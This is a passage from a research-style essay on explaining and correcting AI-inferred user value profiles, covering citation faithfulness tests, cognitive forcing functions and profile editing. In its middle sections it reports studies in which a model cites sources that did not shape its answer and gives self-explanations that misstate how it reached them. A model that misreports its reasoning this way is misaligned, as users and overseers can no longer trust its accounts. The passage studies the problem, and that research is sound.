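Sun's thesis offers some support for that compromise. It describes CLUE, the method behind the uncertainty explanations, which finds phrases that agree or conflict and has the model refer to them. A version that kept the model close to those phrases reflected its uncertainty more faithfully, but people rated a looser version more helpful. Sun suspects the phrases left out context that readers consider important.

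Ding and colleagues found that five citations earned no more trust than one, although people who saw five were more likely to check them. There is another reason to show more than one snippet when inferring a value, because a value should hold across situations. Two complaints about money from different months, one about rent and one about a friend's salary, are stronger evidence than three from the same bad evening, which are close to a single piece of evidence.

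However, almost any claim about a person will find some support in a month of chat. Suppose that 3% of the messages of someone who doesn't care about a value could still pass for a sign of it. A search through 159 messages, the average in Yun and colleagues' study, would turn up about five. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁵⁹ = 99%

A supporting quotation alone is weak evidence, because the system could probably have found one for the opposite claim too. The system should search equally hard for quotations supporting each claim and show what it finds. Warren and colleagues raise a related concern about explanations that pick evidence selectively. Their participants often noticed when an explanation didn't match the documents, but might not have noticed with longer documents.

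Showing one passage for each side can also mislead if 12 messages support the inference and one contradicts it, so the system should show the counts beside the examples. A user who sees "12 messages for, 1 against" can still decide that the one against is the one that matters, perhaps because she wrote it after a funeral and the others were small talk.

When an inference rests on the user never having mentioned a topic, there is no passage to quote. A system that always attaches a snippet would have to show P6 some loosely related remark, which he might take for evidence about national security. It would be more honest to leave the score blank and show the result of the search: "You sent 159 messages and none of them discussed the country's security." He can check this and correct it if the search missed something, for example because he used a different word or language.

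### A quotation can support a score that it didn't produce

Even when the system quotes a whole message in context and the message supports the inference, the score may have come from something else. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale or cited snippet reflects what produced the output. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from correctness in systems that look up documents, answer a question from them and cite them. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the document also influenced the statement.

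Wallat and colleagues give the example of someone asking a model for the capital of Germany. The model may answer "Berlin" from its training, then cite a retrieved document that supports it. They call this post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and citation as if the model had relied on the document.

A model that infers values could do the same with its generalizations about people. It might rate a young student high on self-direction because it would rate most young students that way, and then quote a real sentence of hers that supports the score. If she objected that the sentence was a joke, and the system accepted this, the score might still not change, because it had never depended on the sentence. The same could happen with each further quotation she disputed.

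To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues had the model Command R+ answer questions using Wikipedia documents and cite its sources. They took short phrases from its answers, usually a name or a couple of words, added them to the end of other documents, and ran the questions again. If the question is which penguin is largest, a document that merely ends with "Emperor penguin" offers no evidence for the answer, so a model that cited it was probably matching words.

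When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where it repeated its earlier statement. The rate was 57% when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The 57% measures how often the model cited a document after the phrase was planted in it, though Wallat and colleagues describe it as the share of citations that are unfaithful. Ordinary answers may contain fewer such citations. The researchers tested only one model, from 2024, and didn't examine its internal workings. The result does show that a model can cite a document because the words match.

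Wallat and colleagues point out that citations are unfaithful by design if a system writes its answer first and looks for sources afterwards. A designer of value profiles can avoid this by having one run of the model select passages and a separate run score the person from those passages alone. The score then can't depend on a message that the user doesn't see, though it can still reflect a poor selection of passages or the model's assumptions about people in general.

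Asking the model why it gave a score doesn't solve the problem, and neither do self-generated counterfactuals. Sun reviews recent tests of self-explanations. In one common test, researchers insert a word into the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the word. In tests of step-by-step reasoning, they plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it. An omission doesn't always prove that the explanation is unfaithful, since according to research Sun cites, the model may have run out of room to include everything.

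Different tests of faithfulness also give different results. Sun and colleagues trained three models to do better on one measure of faithfulness at a time, then scored them on six. Gains on one measure often did not carry over to the others. A company's good result on a single test is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

Users can easily miss all this. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations described, at least in part, how it had reached its answers. Three others, who knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

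Tools that highlight the words a model relied on can be unreliable. Sun tested several on questions where the supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, or where two passages contradicted each other, so the answer showed which information the model had used. Widely used tools were poor at identifying that information, and every tool's results varied with the position of the passage and the length of the text. A score of 6 doesn't show which information the model used, because many different messages could have led to it, so the designer has to change the messages and see whether the score changes.

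### Removing a passage and running the inference again

Designers can also use the test for contrastive reasons, deleting messages and rerunning the inference, to check whether an inference rests on a cited snippet. The score can change for other reasons, so the designer compares the effect of removing the cited message with the effect of removing an uncited message of similar length.

Alice was ill with a fever but sent a message offering to finish a client handoff that night. Suppose a model cites that message and gives her a 6 for how important being dependable is to her. The scores below are invented, with ten runs for each version of her chats.

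| What the model reads | Scores in ten runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alice's messages | Eight 6s, two 5s | 5.8 |
| All except the cited message | Two 5s, seven 4s, one 3 | 4.1 |
| All except an uncited message | Seven 6s, three 5s | 5.7 |
| No messages | Two 5s, eight 4s | 4.2 |

Removing the cited message lowers the mean by 1.7 points, and removing the other one lowers it by 0.1. The effect of the citation is the difference between them:

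5.7 − 4.1 = 1.6 points

With this much variation between runs, the standard error of that difference is about 0.24, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The last row shows that without the handoff message, the model rates Alice about as it would rate a stranger, so its rating of her dependability rests almost entirely on one offer made on one evening. The snippet is faithful, and it also shows that the rating is based on little evidence.

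A single run of each version could easily mislead. Even with nothing removed, the first run has an 80% chance of giving a 6 and the second has a 20% chance of giving a 5, so the score would appear to drop 16% of the time. The uncited message might also happen to matter. A more careful evaluator removes 19 different uncited messages, one at a time. If the cited message were no different from these, removing it would have a one in 20 chance of producing the largest drop.

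A faithful citation can look unfaithful when several messages support the same inference. Suppose Alice had also written about covering a colleague's shift and about never cancelling on friends. If the model disregards any one of the three messages, the other two still support the inference, and the mean stays at 5.7. An evaluator who stopped there would conclude that the handoff message had played no part. Removing all three might lower the mean to 4.3, while removing three uncited messages leaves it at 5.7, which would show that the inference depends on the cited messages as a group.

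If someone alters the cited information, Wallat and colleagues expect a faithful system either to change its statement or to fall back on other evidence or on its memory. An unchanged score is therefore not enough to show that a citation is unfaithful.

In this case, the designer can run the reverse test, keeping only the cited message and checking whether the score stays the same. Researchers call this test sufficiency and the removal test comprehensiveness. If the handoff message alone produces a mean of 5.6, compared with 4.2 for no messages, it is enough to support the score even though the score doesn't depend on it. The explanation could then say that several messages point the same way and show two or three of them.

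The score might also stay at 5.7 after the designer removes all the cited messages, and be 5.6 when the model is given no chats. In that case the model would have given anyone much the same score. The quotations don't support the score, and the system should either remove them or tell the user that the score reflects the model's assumptions about most people. If an uncited message moves the score more than the cited one, the system has shown Alice the wrong passage, and any objection she makes will be about a message that had less effect on the score.

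Deleting a message doesn't remove its information if the chat repeats it elsewhere. If the chatbot replied that it hoped the handoff went well, the designer has to delete that reply and any later mention too. Sun notes that removal can also take away useful context or leave unnatural text, which a model may respond to oddly. Comparing the result with the effect of deleting uncited messages helps reveal some of these side effects, especially if the uncited messages come from the same part of the conversation and the designer deletes their replies as well.

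If a topic never came up, there is no passage to remove, so the designer has to test its effect by adding one. The designer adds an invented message to a copy of P6's chats, in which he mentions following a debate about national defence, and adds an equally long message about the weather to another copy. If only the message about defence raises his score of 2, the low score came from the missing topic.

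These checks take 1,160 runs per person if each run scores the whole questionnaire and each of the 57 answers cites a different message. That total includes ten runs without each cited message, ten without each matching uncited message, and 20 shared runs for the first and last rows of the table. A company could do this for a sample of users before launch and afterwards only for inferences that people dispute.

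A citation can pass all these tests and still be a bad reason for an inference. For example, if P1's wealth score rose when the designer removed the kebab, that would show that the kebab had affected the score, but it would still be a bad reason for judging his wealth.

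## Making the user judge before accepting the explanation

A rival reading, a percentage and a snippet all give the user more to read, and many people in the experiments on sources never opened them. Cognitive forcing functions instead require the user to think before she can accept a claim. The idea comes largely from medicine, where doctors use checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, and Yun and colleagues took their three forms of cognitive forcing from that work.

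Explanation on request hides the AI's answer until the user asks for it, because people can resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. Asking users for their own answer first protects them from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. A delay gives users time to form a guess, which they can then test against the explanation.

Designers have since proposed other forms. One is a partial explanation, which gives some of the reasoning and leaves the user to complete it. Another is a question that asks the user for the reasoning. Miller's Evaluative AI offers evidence for and against several options and recommends none. The table applies all six forms to Alice, who offered to finish a client handoff while she had a fever.

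| Form | What Alice sees first | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation on request | A note that the system has inferred something from her sick-leave chat | Ask to see it |
| Own answer first | "How much does it matter to you that others can depend on you?" | Answer from 1 to 6 |
| Delay | Her message about the handoff, for 30 seconds | Wait, and perhaps think |
| Partial explanation | The message, and a note that she was ill when she sent it | Work out what it implies |
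| Question | "What made you offer to finish the handoff?" | Give her own reason |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against dependability, face and personal security | Choose one, several or none |

In the 2021 experiment, the on-request button hid both the AI's answer and its reasons, whereas Yun and colleagues propose revealing the reasoning on request. If Alice can already read that dependability matters greatly to her, she knows the AI's conclusion before she starts to think, and the button only makes the reasons harder to inspect. It would be better to hide the conclusion and keep her message visible.

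### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people in the United States pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, picking from about ten options each time. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for flavour and carbohydrates. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

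Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Others had to click a button, answer first, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. The researchers excluded another 49 people who mostly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the results come from people who were paying some attention.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing function |
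|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of source | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation immediately did 41 percentage points worse than people with no AI, and the forcing functions reduced that gap by 19 points. The three forms didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one a designer should choose. The confidence figure didn't make a significant difference either. When the researchers counted only people who copied both of the AI's choices, the forcing functions didn't significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice (30% against 26%).

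Friction didn't improve accuracy over all the questions, and the averages suggest why. Since the AI was right on three quarters of them, people must have found the main source on about 72% of those questions with an immediate explanation and about 67% with a forcing function. They rejected more wrong suggestions but also a few more right ones. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, the two designs do equally well when

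72p + 8(1 − p) = 67p + 27(1 − p)

which gives *p* = 79%. Below that, friction helps. The loss of five points is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and if it were really ten, the break-even point would fall to 66%. The accuracy of the model in Yun and colleagues' study was below both figures, even counting every answer within a point as right. Friction would therefore pay if people judged claims about themselves as they judged carbohydrates, which nobody has shown.

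The experiment is also known for a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, because people who caught more of the AI's mistakes tended to trust and like the system less. However, average trust was only slightly lower with friction (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91), and the differences in trust and preference were not statistically significant. People did find the designs with friction more complex. The correlation alone doesn't show that friction caused the dislike, since someone who distrusts an AI will probably rate it lower and follow it less whatever the interface looks like.

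Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half, friction reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong choices from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers conclude that friction mainly helps people who already enjoy thinking and may widen the gap between the two groups. They may be right, but a significant drop in one half and a non-significant drop in the other don't show that the drops differ. When the AI was wrong, friction also made both halves better at finding the main source, by 21 points in the higher-scoring half and 17 in the other.

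The people who enjoyed thinking were also the ones who disliked the friction. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while the other half's stayed at 3.93. A company that removed the friction because these people complained might be removing it for the users it had helped most.

### What later experiments add

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong et al., 2025) tested partial explanations and also found that their effect depended on need for cognition. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that participants engaged with the task when they felt able to reason it through without help, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. People could therefore be willing to reason about the values a system infers about them when they can draw on their own memories, as Alice can when she recalls why she offered to finish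 the handoff. But a person who has never thought about whether she values tradition may feel that the system is better placed to say, and so rely on its inference.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it only in some cases made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But people also ignored correct advice more often, in line with the averages from 2021. A designer who counts only the wrong inferences that users reject will miss the correct ones they reject too.

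Applying friction only where it is likely to help might reduce its drawbacks. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) explores such "selective frictions" with 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. In the version without added friction, participants press a button to consult a language model, which highlights one answer, sometimes the wrong one. The mix of subjects suits the idea because a biology teacher, for example, may need the model's help with foreign policy but not with cells. Similarly, a user of a value profile knows more than the system about why she did something, but may know less about how her answers compare with other people's. Friction is more useful for claims about her reasons, because she has something to add when she stops to think.

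An experiment on writing deals more directly with values, although they are the AI's and not the user's. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts with an AI that suggested wording. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the text by 20% on average. Participants who saw the chart without a comparison to their own values also used more distinctive wording.

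Some of these participants answered the same questions about themselves before they saw the chart, which is similar to asking for the user's own answer first. But the comparison group also answered the questions before writing and never saw a chart, so the questions alone can't explain the drop. Gao and colleagues had expected a direct comparison with participants' own values to help most, but it didn't for distinctive wording. Showing people their own answers beside the machine's may therefore do less to make them think independently than designers assume.

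Results across the wider field are mixed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The interventions had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Not all of them were forcing functions, so these counts don't measure how often friction works, but they do show that a designer can't assume an intervention will help. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, which is another reason for caution in applying the results to users' own values, because every user has a lifetime of evidence about those that no experimenter can supply.

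### Evidence for several readings and no recommendation

Miller objects in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that a forcing function can make users think harder without helping them evaluate the alternatives. Withholding a recommendation prompts people to consider and weigh other options, but the explanation covers only the machine's decision.

Suppose Alice answers that dependability matters to her at 3 out of 6, waits, and then reads why the system chose 6. She has made her own judgement first, but the explanation still supports only one reading. Evaluative AI would show her that her offer to finish the handoff supports dependability but also fits a fear of looking lazy, and that she has never mentioned worrying about money. It might also show her a message in which she cancelled on a colleague. A contrastive reason compares two readings and usually favours one,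 whereas evaluative AI leaves the choice to her.

*How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) describes a planned trial of a related design. At least 50 doctors and medical students will each diagnose ten difficult cases adapted from a medical journal. For five cases, an AI that is right 80% of the time gives one diagnosis and a persuasive explanation. For the other five, participants read a persuasive argument for each of two diagnoses. One group receives both arguments from a single system, and the other from two systems that disagree. Fregosi calls this the Judicial protocol because the doctor acts as the judge.

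Fregosi expects doctors to feel more responsible for their decisions under the Judicial protocol but to be more accurate with a single recommendation, although an exploratory study gave encouraging early results on accuracy. A doctor who always followed the single recommendation would get 80% of cases right, while one who knew nothing and chose between two arguments would get 50%, so accuracy under the protocol depends on what the doctor already knows. Participants finish all five ordinary cases before starting the others, so practice or tiredness could affect the comparison.

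Unlike evaluative AI, the Judicial protocol presents arguments that are meant to persuade and needn't be factual. That may be tolerable in a study where one of the two diagnoses is always right and the researchers know which. But if Alice read two eloquent, partly untrue arguments about her character, she could believe the better written one, and she couldn't check it against a medical journal. A system that shows her several interpretations of her values should use only evidence from her messages, state what counts against each interpretation and let her reject them all.

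### When people find checking worthwhile

In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report that explanations can reduce overreliance without forcing functions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by it. In five studies with 731 people, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't make checking easy enough.

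A simple version of this account applies to an inferred value. Let *e* be the chance, in the user's view, that the inference is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* what she would lose by accepting it, and *k* the cost of checking. Checking is worth her while when

e × d × L > k

Suppose a user would give ten minutes of her time to keep a wrong value out of her profile, and a one-minute check reveals half of all errors. If she thinks the inference has a 36% chance of being wrong, checking is worth 0.36 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.8 minutes, so she should check. If the screen shows 95% confidence and she believes it, checking is worth only 0.25 minutes, and she will sensibly skip it. The developer should then correct the percentage before adding any steps that slow her down.

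Each part of the explanation affects a different term. A snippet in plain view lowers *k*. A rival reading raises *d*, because she then knows what to look for. Telling her how the system will use the inference helps her judge *L*, which she will otherwise probably underestimate. If advertisers will receive the inference, for example, the interface should disclose that.

On this account, a designer who wants Alice to check an inference should also let her open the supporting messages in one action, since hiding them behind a button makes checking harder. Before she can press "Accept", the system should ask her for a little work, such as choosing between two readings, so that it is harder to confirm the inference without thinking.

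### What answering first does and doesn't protect

Asking users for their own view before they see the inference seems like the natural choice when the claim is about them. A user who has just written down a rating of 5 knows what her view was, so a fluent explanation can't replace it without her noticing. If the system's rating differs from hers, she also knows exactly what to ask about.

But P6 had already answered 5, could see that answer beside the model's reasoning, and still deferred to the model. In the later experiment with exercises, people answered first and then read an argument against their choice, and answering first didn't help them reject wrong advice either. In the 2021 experiment, the explanation gave figures for carbohydrates and flavour and didn't argue against anyone's choice. People may be more likely to keep their first answer after reading neutral information than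 after reading an argument against it.

A number alone also gives the user little evidence for disputing the model's explanation. If the system had asked P6 for a reason or an example along with his 5, he might have written that he chose where to study partly because the country was stable. He could then have compared that with the model's statement that he never discussed the subject. Nobody has tested whether asking for reasons or examples works, and writing one takes longer than ticking a box.

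Answering first can also lead someone who has misread a question, as P2 did, to defend her answer just because it is hers. To make such an answer easier to abandon, the interface can offer "I'm not sure" as a choice, show the wording of the question again beside the result, and let the user change her number without justifying herself. It shouldn't praise her for sticking to her answer or for moving towards the system's.

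Finally, asking the question gives the company more information. A user who answers "How important is your religion to you?" has told the company more than it had inferred. For sensitive values, she should be able to answer on her own device without the company storing the answer, or delete the inference without answering.

### Choosing which inferences get friction

Friction on every item would be exhausting. A delay of 30 seconds on each of the 57 questionnaire items adds up to 28.5 minutes, but on six it takes three. The designer has to choose, and the rates from 2021 give a rough way of doing so. Friction gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and cost about five when it was right. If *w* is the chance that the inference is wrong, *H* the harm of accepting a wrong one and *B* the loss from rejecting a right one, friction pays, leaving time aside, when

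19 × w × H > 5 × (1 − w) × B

If accepting a wrong inference is as bad as rejecting a right one, making the user judge first is justified only when the chance of error exceeds 21%. If accepting a wrong inference is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 8%. These figures come from data on meals and will differ for values, but the rule shows why weak support for an inference and serious consequences can each justify the added friction.

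| Inference | Treatment |
|---|---|
| An assistant would use it to turn down a job offer for the user | Own answer first, then evidence for several readings |
| It concerns religion, politics or health | Private answer, with deletion always available |
| It rests on one message, or a second model disagrees | Rival reading and a question about that message |
| The chats contain no evidence either way | No score and no friction |
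| It affects only the order of film suggestions | No friction, but an easy way to change it |

Weak support for an inference justifies making the user pause to judge it, but only up to a point. When nothing supports the inference, leaving the value blank takes less of the user's time than a forcing function. If several messages support an inference and an error would do little harm, it should go through without a pause. The system should also avoid asking at a bad time. A person who writes to a chatbot late at night about her father's illness shouldn't have to rate the importance of family before it replies, and the system can ask any questions about her values another day.

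### Habituation and people with little time

The 2021 experiment took 15 minutes on average, but a system might use someone's value profile for years. De Jong points out that researchers have mostly tested such steps in single sessions, and that the effect of repeated prompts may wear off as users learn to answer them without thinking, just as people dismiss familiar warnings. A user who has seen "What do you think?" 40 times may enter a 4 each time to get past it. The system would then store 40 unconsidered answers that look like considered judgements.

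Keeping friction rare is the simplest defence against habituation. Varying its form may also help, since a 2015 study by Anderson and colleagues, cited by de Jong, found that warnings which change their appearance reduce habituation in the brain. De Jong also raises the possibility that people will come to reflect only when prompted. Someone who relies on her chatbot to question its own claims about her could then be less prepared for a system that never does.

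Instead of prompting users again, a system can give them feedback on their own habits. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) presents an interface that shows people, as they write, how closely their text follows an AI's suggestions. In a trial with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. A value profile could similarly show a user that she has accepted 19 of the last 20 inferences. That might prompt her to look at them again, but it wouldn't show whether she was right to accept those 19.

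A half-minute delay may be welcome to someone exploring her profile on a Sunday but too long for a nurse between shifts. De Jong describes how workplaces that reward speed leave little room for reflection, and how companies are under pressure to remove friction when a rival product doesn't have it. Users should therefore be able to skip the judgment without penalty. If the nurse closes the screen, the system should mark the inference as unconfirmed and not use it for anything consequential. If it treated skipping as acceptance, the people with the least time would end up with the least accurate profiles.

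### Whether friction shifts the developer's duty onto the user

A critic could object that this makes customers do the company's job. The company chose to infer people's values and expects to profit from doing so, but it asks them to find its mistakes without pay. If a user accepts a wrong inference, the company can even cite her click as proof that she agreed.

The objection is right about many of the errors in this field. A developer could have found without P1's help that a cheap kebab is weak evidence about whether someone wants to be rich, and could have stopped the model from treating P6's silence as indifference. Calibration, abstention and the removal of cited messages all happen before a user sees anything, and a company should do them however much friction it adds for the user.

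Some errors remain that only the user can correct. No test on P19's chats would have shown for certain that he was provoking the chatbot for fun, and a company that decided without asking him would be claiming to know him better than he knows himself. Asking him is reasonable if the question is short, comes after the developer's own checks and concerns something only he knows. His click should count as his opinion at that moment, and he should still be able to complain later. If the company can't use an inference until the user answers, asking too many questions will leave it with fewer inferences to use, so it has a reason to ask only about those it has already tried to get right.

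## Letting an objection change the profile

People who object to an inference want different things done about it. Some want to correct it, some want to keep it from advertisers, and some want it to expire when the task it came from ends. Monteiro and colleagues found all three wishes among the 18 ChatGPT users who reviewed inferences drawn from their own chats.

Their tool, the Reflective Layer, read up to 100 of each person's most recent conversations, and up to four messages from each conversation. One model extracted facts from the messages, and a stronger one made inferences in six categories: identity, psychometric traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Values came under psychometric traits, along with personality and thinking style. Every inference had a confidence score, a sensitivity score and links to the messages it was based on.

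On average, the tool drew 411 inferences about each person from 208 messages, or almost two per message. Each participant rated about 12 of them. Participants picked one inference from every category, and the tool added the most sensitive one left in that category. The 215 ratings cover only 3% of the inferences, and neither the participants' picks nor the tool's were random, so the ratings don't show how accurate or upsetting such inferences are in general.

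Participants considered 77% of the rated inferences accurate and about 16% inaccurate, and had no view on the rest. They judged each inference after reading it, so some may have deferred to it, as P6 did. They were mostly curious, with interest averaging 4.3 and upset averaging 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. One said the tool was "almost like a journal". But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

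Discomfort came mainly from 22 inaccurate inferences and 15 accurate ones. In one of the inaccurate cases, the tool had treated a job advert that a participant pasted into a chat as a description of the participant. One of the accurate inferences was about legal records and gender identity. Correction would help with the inaccurate inferences, but participants needed a way to hide or restrict the accurate ones. About 12 other inferences were inaccurate but made no one uncomfortable, and a company that waits for complaints would probably never hear about errors like those.

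Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Type of inference | Used by the chatbot's provider | Used by advertisers | Used by outside tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

The other four categories, including the one that contains values, showed no consistent pattern. Once Monteiro and colleagues took the other ratings into account, accuracy didn't significantly predict comfort with any of the three uses. So a company can't expect people to accept advertising based on their values just because it has inferred those values correctly.

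### What a user can object to

A single "This is wrong" button can't record which part of an inference the user rejects, and each kind of objection requires a different change to the profile.

| What the user rejects or adds | Example | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The snippet | "I pasted that. My brother wrote it." | Discard the message as evidence and run the inference again |
| The reading | "I was only playing with the chatbot." | Keep the message but drop the conclusion |
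| The degree | "It matters to me, but it's a 3, not a 6." | Change the score |
| Context | "That's only until my probation ends." | Limit the claim to work and give it an end date |
| The use | "True, but advertisers shouldn't have it." | Keep the inference and block the recipient |
| The inference itself | "Don't draw conclusions about my religion." | Delete it and stop making others like it |

Several participants complained that the tool had ignored why they wrote something. One had brainstormed about acting for a business class, and the tool listed acting as an interest. Others found inferences based on class assignments or on messages from someone who shared their account. Developers can prevent some of these errors by not drawing conclusions about users from text they pasted in or tasks they did for someone else.

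Monteiro and colleagues propose different controls for different stages. Users could accept or reject an inference when the system makes it, and later correct it, restrict it or let it expire. They would also approve each outside recipient and purpose separately. The researchers recorded what people wanted to be able to do but did not measure how well they would use such controls.

This plan is hard to carry out in full because there are so many inferences. Reviewing 411 of them at ten seconds each would take 69 minutes. Defaults can reduce the work, for example by keeping all inferences about relationships private until the user decides otherwise. But participants' ratings varied a lot within each category, so some people would want a different default.

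### Correcting one answer moves all 19 values

P10 gave herself a 3 on the importance of never being shamed, and the model gave her a 6. If the system accepts her answer, the mean of the three items for face falls by 1. The average over all 57 items falls by 3/57, or 0.053. Her centred score for face, which is the difference between the two, therefore falls by

1 − 3/57 = 0.947

The other 18 values each rise by 0.053, because centring now subtracts a slightly lower average from them. Centred scores always add up to zero, so these rises cancel the fall in face, and nobody can correct one value without moving the others. A shift of 0.053 rarely matters, but it can take a value from −0.03 to +0.02. If this happens to tradition, the system shouldn't tell P10 that tradition has become more important to her than average, because she only corrected an answer about shame.

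Deleting the model's answer has a much smaller effect than replacing it. In this invented version of P10's profile, the model gave her a 5 on both of the other items for face, and her average over all items is 4.

| | Mean for face | Mean of all items | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 5.333 | 4.000 | +1.333 |
| The 6 replaced with a 3 | 4.333 | 3.947 | +0.386 |
| The 6 deleted | 5.000 | 3.964 | +1.036 |

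If P10 could only delete, her profile would still show public image as far more important to her than most things. Even after the replacement, her score for face stays above average because the two 5s remain. If the model mistook private embarrassment for concern about her image throughout, the 5s are probably wrong for the same reason as the 6. Lowering all three answers by 3 points would take her centred score from +1.333 to −1.509.

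When a user rejects a reading, the system should therefore find every other score that depends on it and ask about them together. Answering one question, such as "Is this also true of how you want others to see you?", is less work for her than finding the other two items herself.

### Why the same inference comes back

The system infers P10's profile from her chats, and changing her 6 to a 3 leaves those chats unchanged. If the system rescores them every month, it will read the same remark about being embarrassed to exist and probably give her another 6.

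Blending the old score with the new one only delays this. Suppose each monthly update takes the average of the stored score and a fresh score of 6. P10's 3 becomes 4.5 after one month, 5.25 after two and 5.63 after three. After *n* updates, her score is

6 − 3 × 0.5ⁿ

Deleting an inference can fail faster. The Reflective Layer compares new inferences with the ones it already holds, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. In a system that works this way, a deleted inference can return at the next update, because the deletion leaves nothing that would contradict a new copy. To prevent this, the system has to record that the user rejected the inference.

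A designer can make a correction last in several ways:

- Lock the user's answer. P10's 3 then survives every update, but it doesn't help the system with the related items, and it may become outdated.
- Give the model her explanation along with the chats. "My embarrassment is private" could improve other scores too, although the model may give one sentence too little weight against a month of messages.
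- Remove the messages behind the inference. This also removes whatever else they contained, and other messages may lead to the same conclusion.

Locking the answer and passing on the explanation work well together, because the lock protects the score she corrected and the explanation informs the rest of the profile. The designer can check the result by running the inference ten times on the corrected record and counting how often the rejected claim returns. The count should include paraphrases, because "avoids being shamed" may come back as "worries about other people's opinions".

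Letting people ban inferences about a topic needs more care, because the ban can reveal something about them. A person who forbids inferences about religion tells the company that the subject is sensitive for her. If the system avoids the topic for everyone unless they ask for it, nobody has to reveal this by requesting a ban.

The correction also has to reach everything the system has built on the inference. Suppose the system concluded from P10's score for face that she would dislike giving presentations, and a calendar tool now declines them for her. Correcting the score helps her little if the calendar tool still relies on the old conclusion. The system therefore needs links from each inference to everything that depends on it, as well as back to the messages it came from.

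### Profiles that people can read and edit

Researchers have looked for recommendation profiles that users can change directly. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes describing a user's interests in "scrutable" language, meaning text short and clear enough for her to review and edit. A system would summarise her ratings or past behaviour in such a text, then choose items using only that text.

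The word "exclusively" matters most for anyone who wants to object. If only the text reaches the part of the system that makes recommendations, an edit to the text has to take effect there. A chatbot that reads both a value profile and the old chats could ignore an edit to the profile and rely on the chats. Even if the profile is its only source, the system would have to preserve the user's edits when it next summarises her behaviour.

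*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a working system that prompts a language model to write such profiles from people's reviews. It misses preferences that the reviews seldom mention. Because the reviews were mostly favourable, with an average rating of 4 out of 5, nearly all the profiles list only what people like. Users therefore need to be able to add to these profiles as well as delete from them. The researchers left repeated user updates to later work, so the paper doesn't show whether edits last.

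According to *SteerEval* (2026), most earlier research found that recommenders based on readable text profiles were about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate. Those findings concern predictions of what people will like, but they suggest that a designer could replace hundreds of separate inferences with a paragraph that a user might actually read.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gathers values differently, through a process that produces "values cards" for its participants. It then builds a moral graph, in which each entry contains a situation and two cards, the second considered wiser than the first for that situation. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said the process left them clearer about what was important to them. But P6's case shows that someone can endorse a description because it persuaded her, so endorsement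 after the process is limited evidence that the cards were accurate.

The graph is still useful for designing corrections, because it separates two things a person might mean by rejecting a value. P10 may be correcting a description, meaning that she doesn't guard her public image, or expressing an aspiration, meaning that she does but would be wiser not to. A profile could store both, for example as "what matters to me now" and "what I want to matter more". An assistant that confuses them might push P10 into situations she isn't ready for, or keep shielding her from situations she wants to face.

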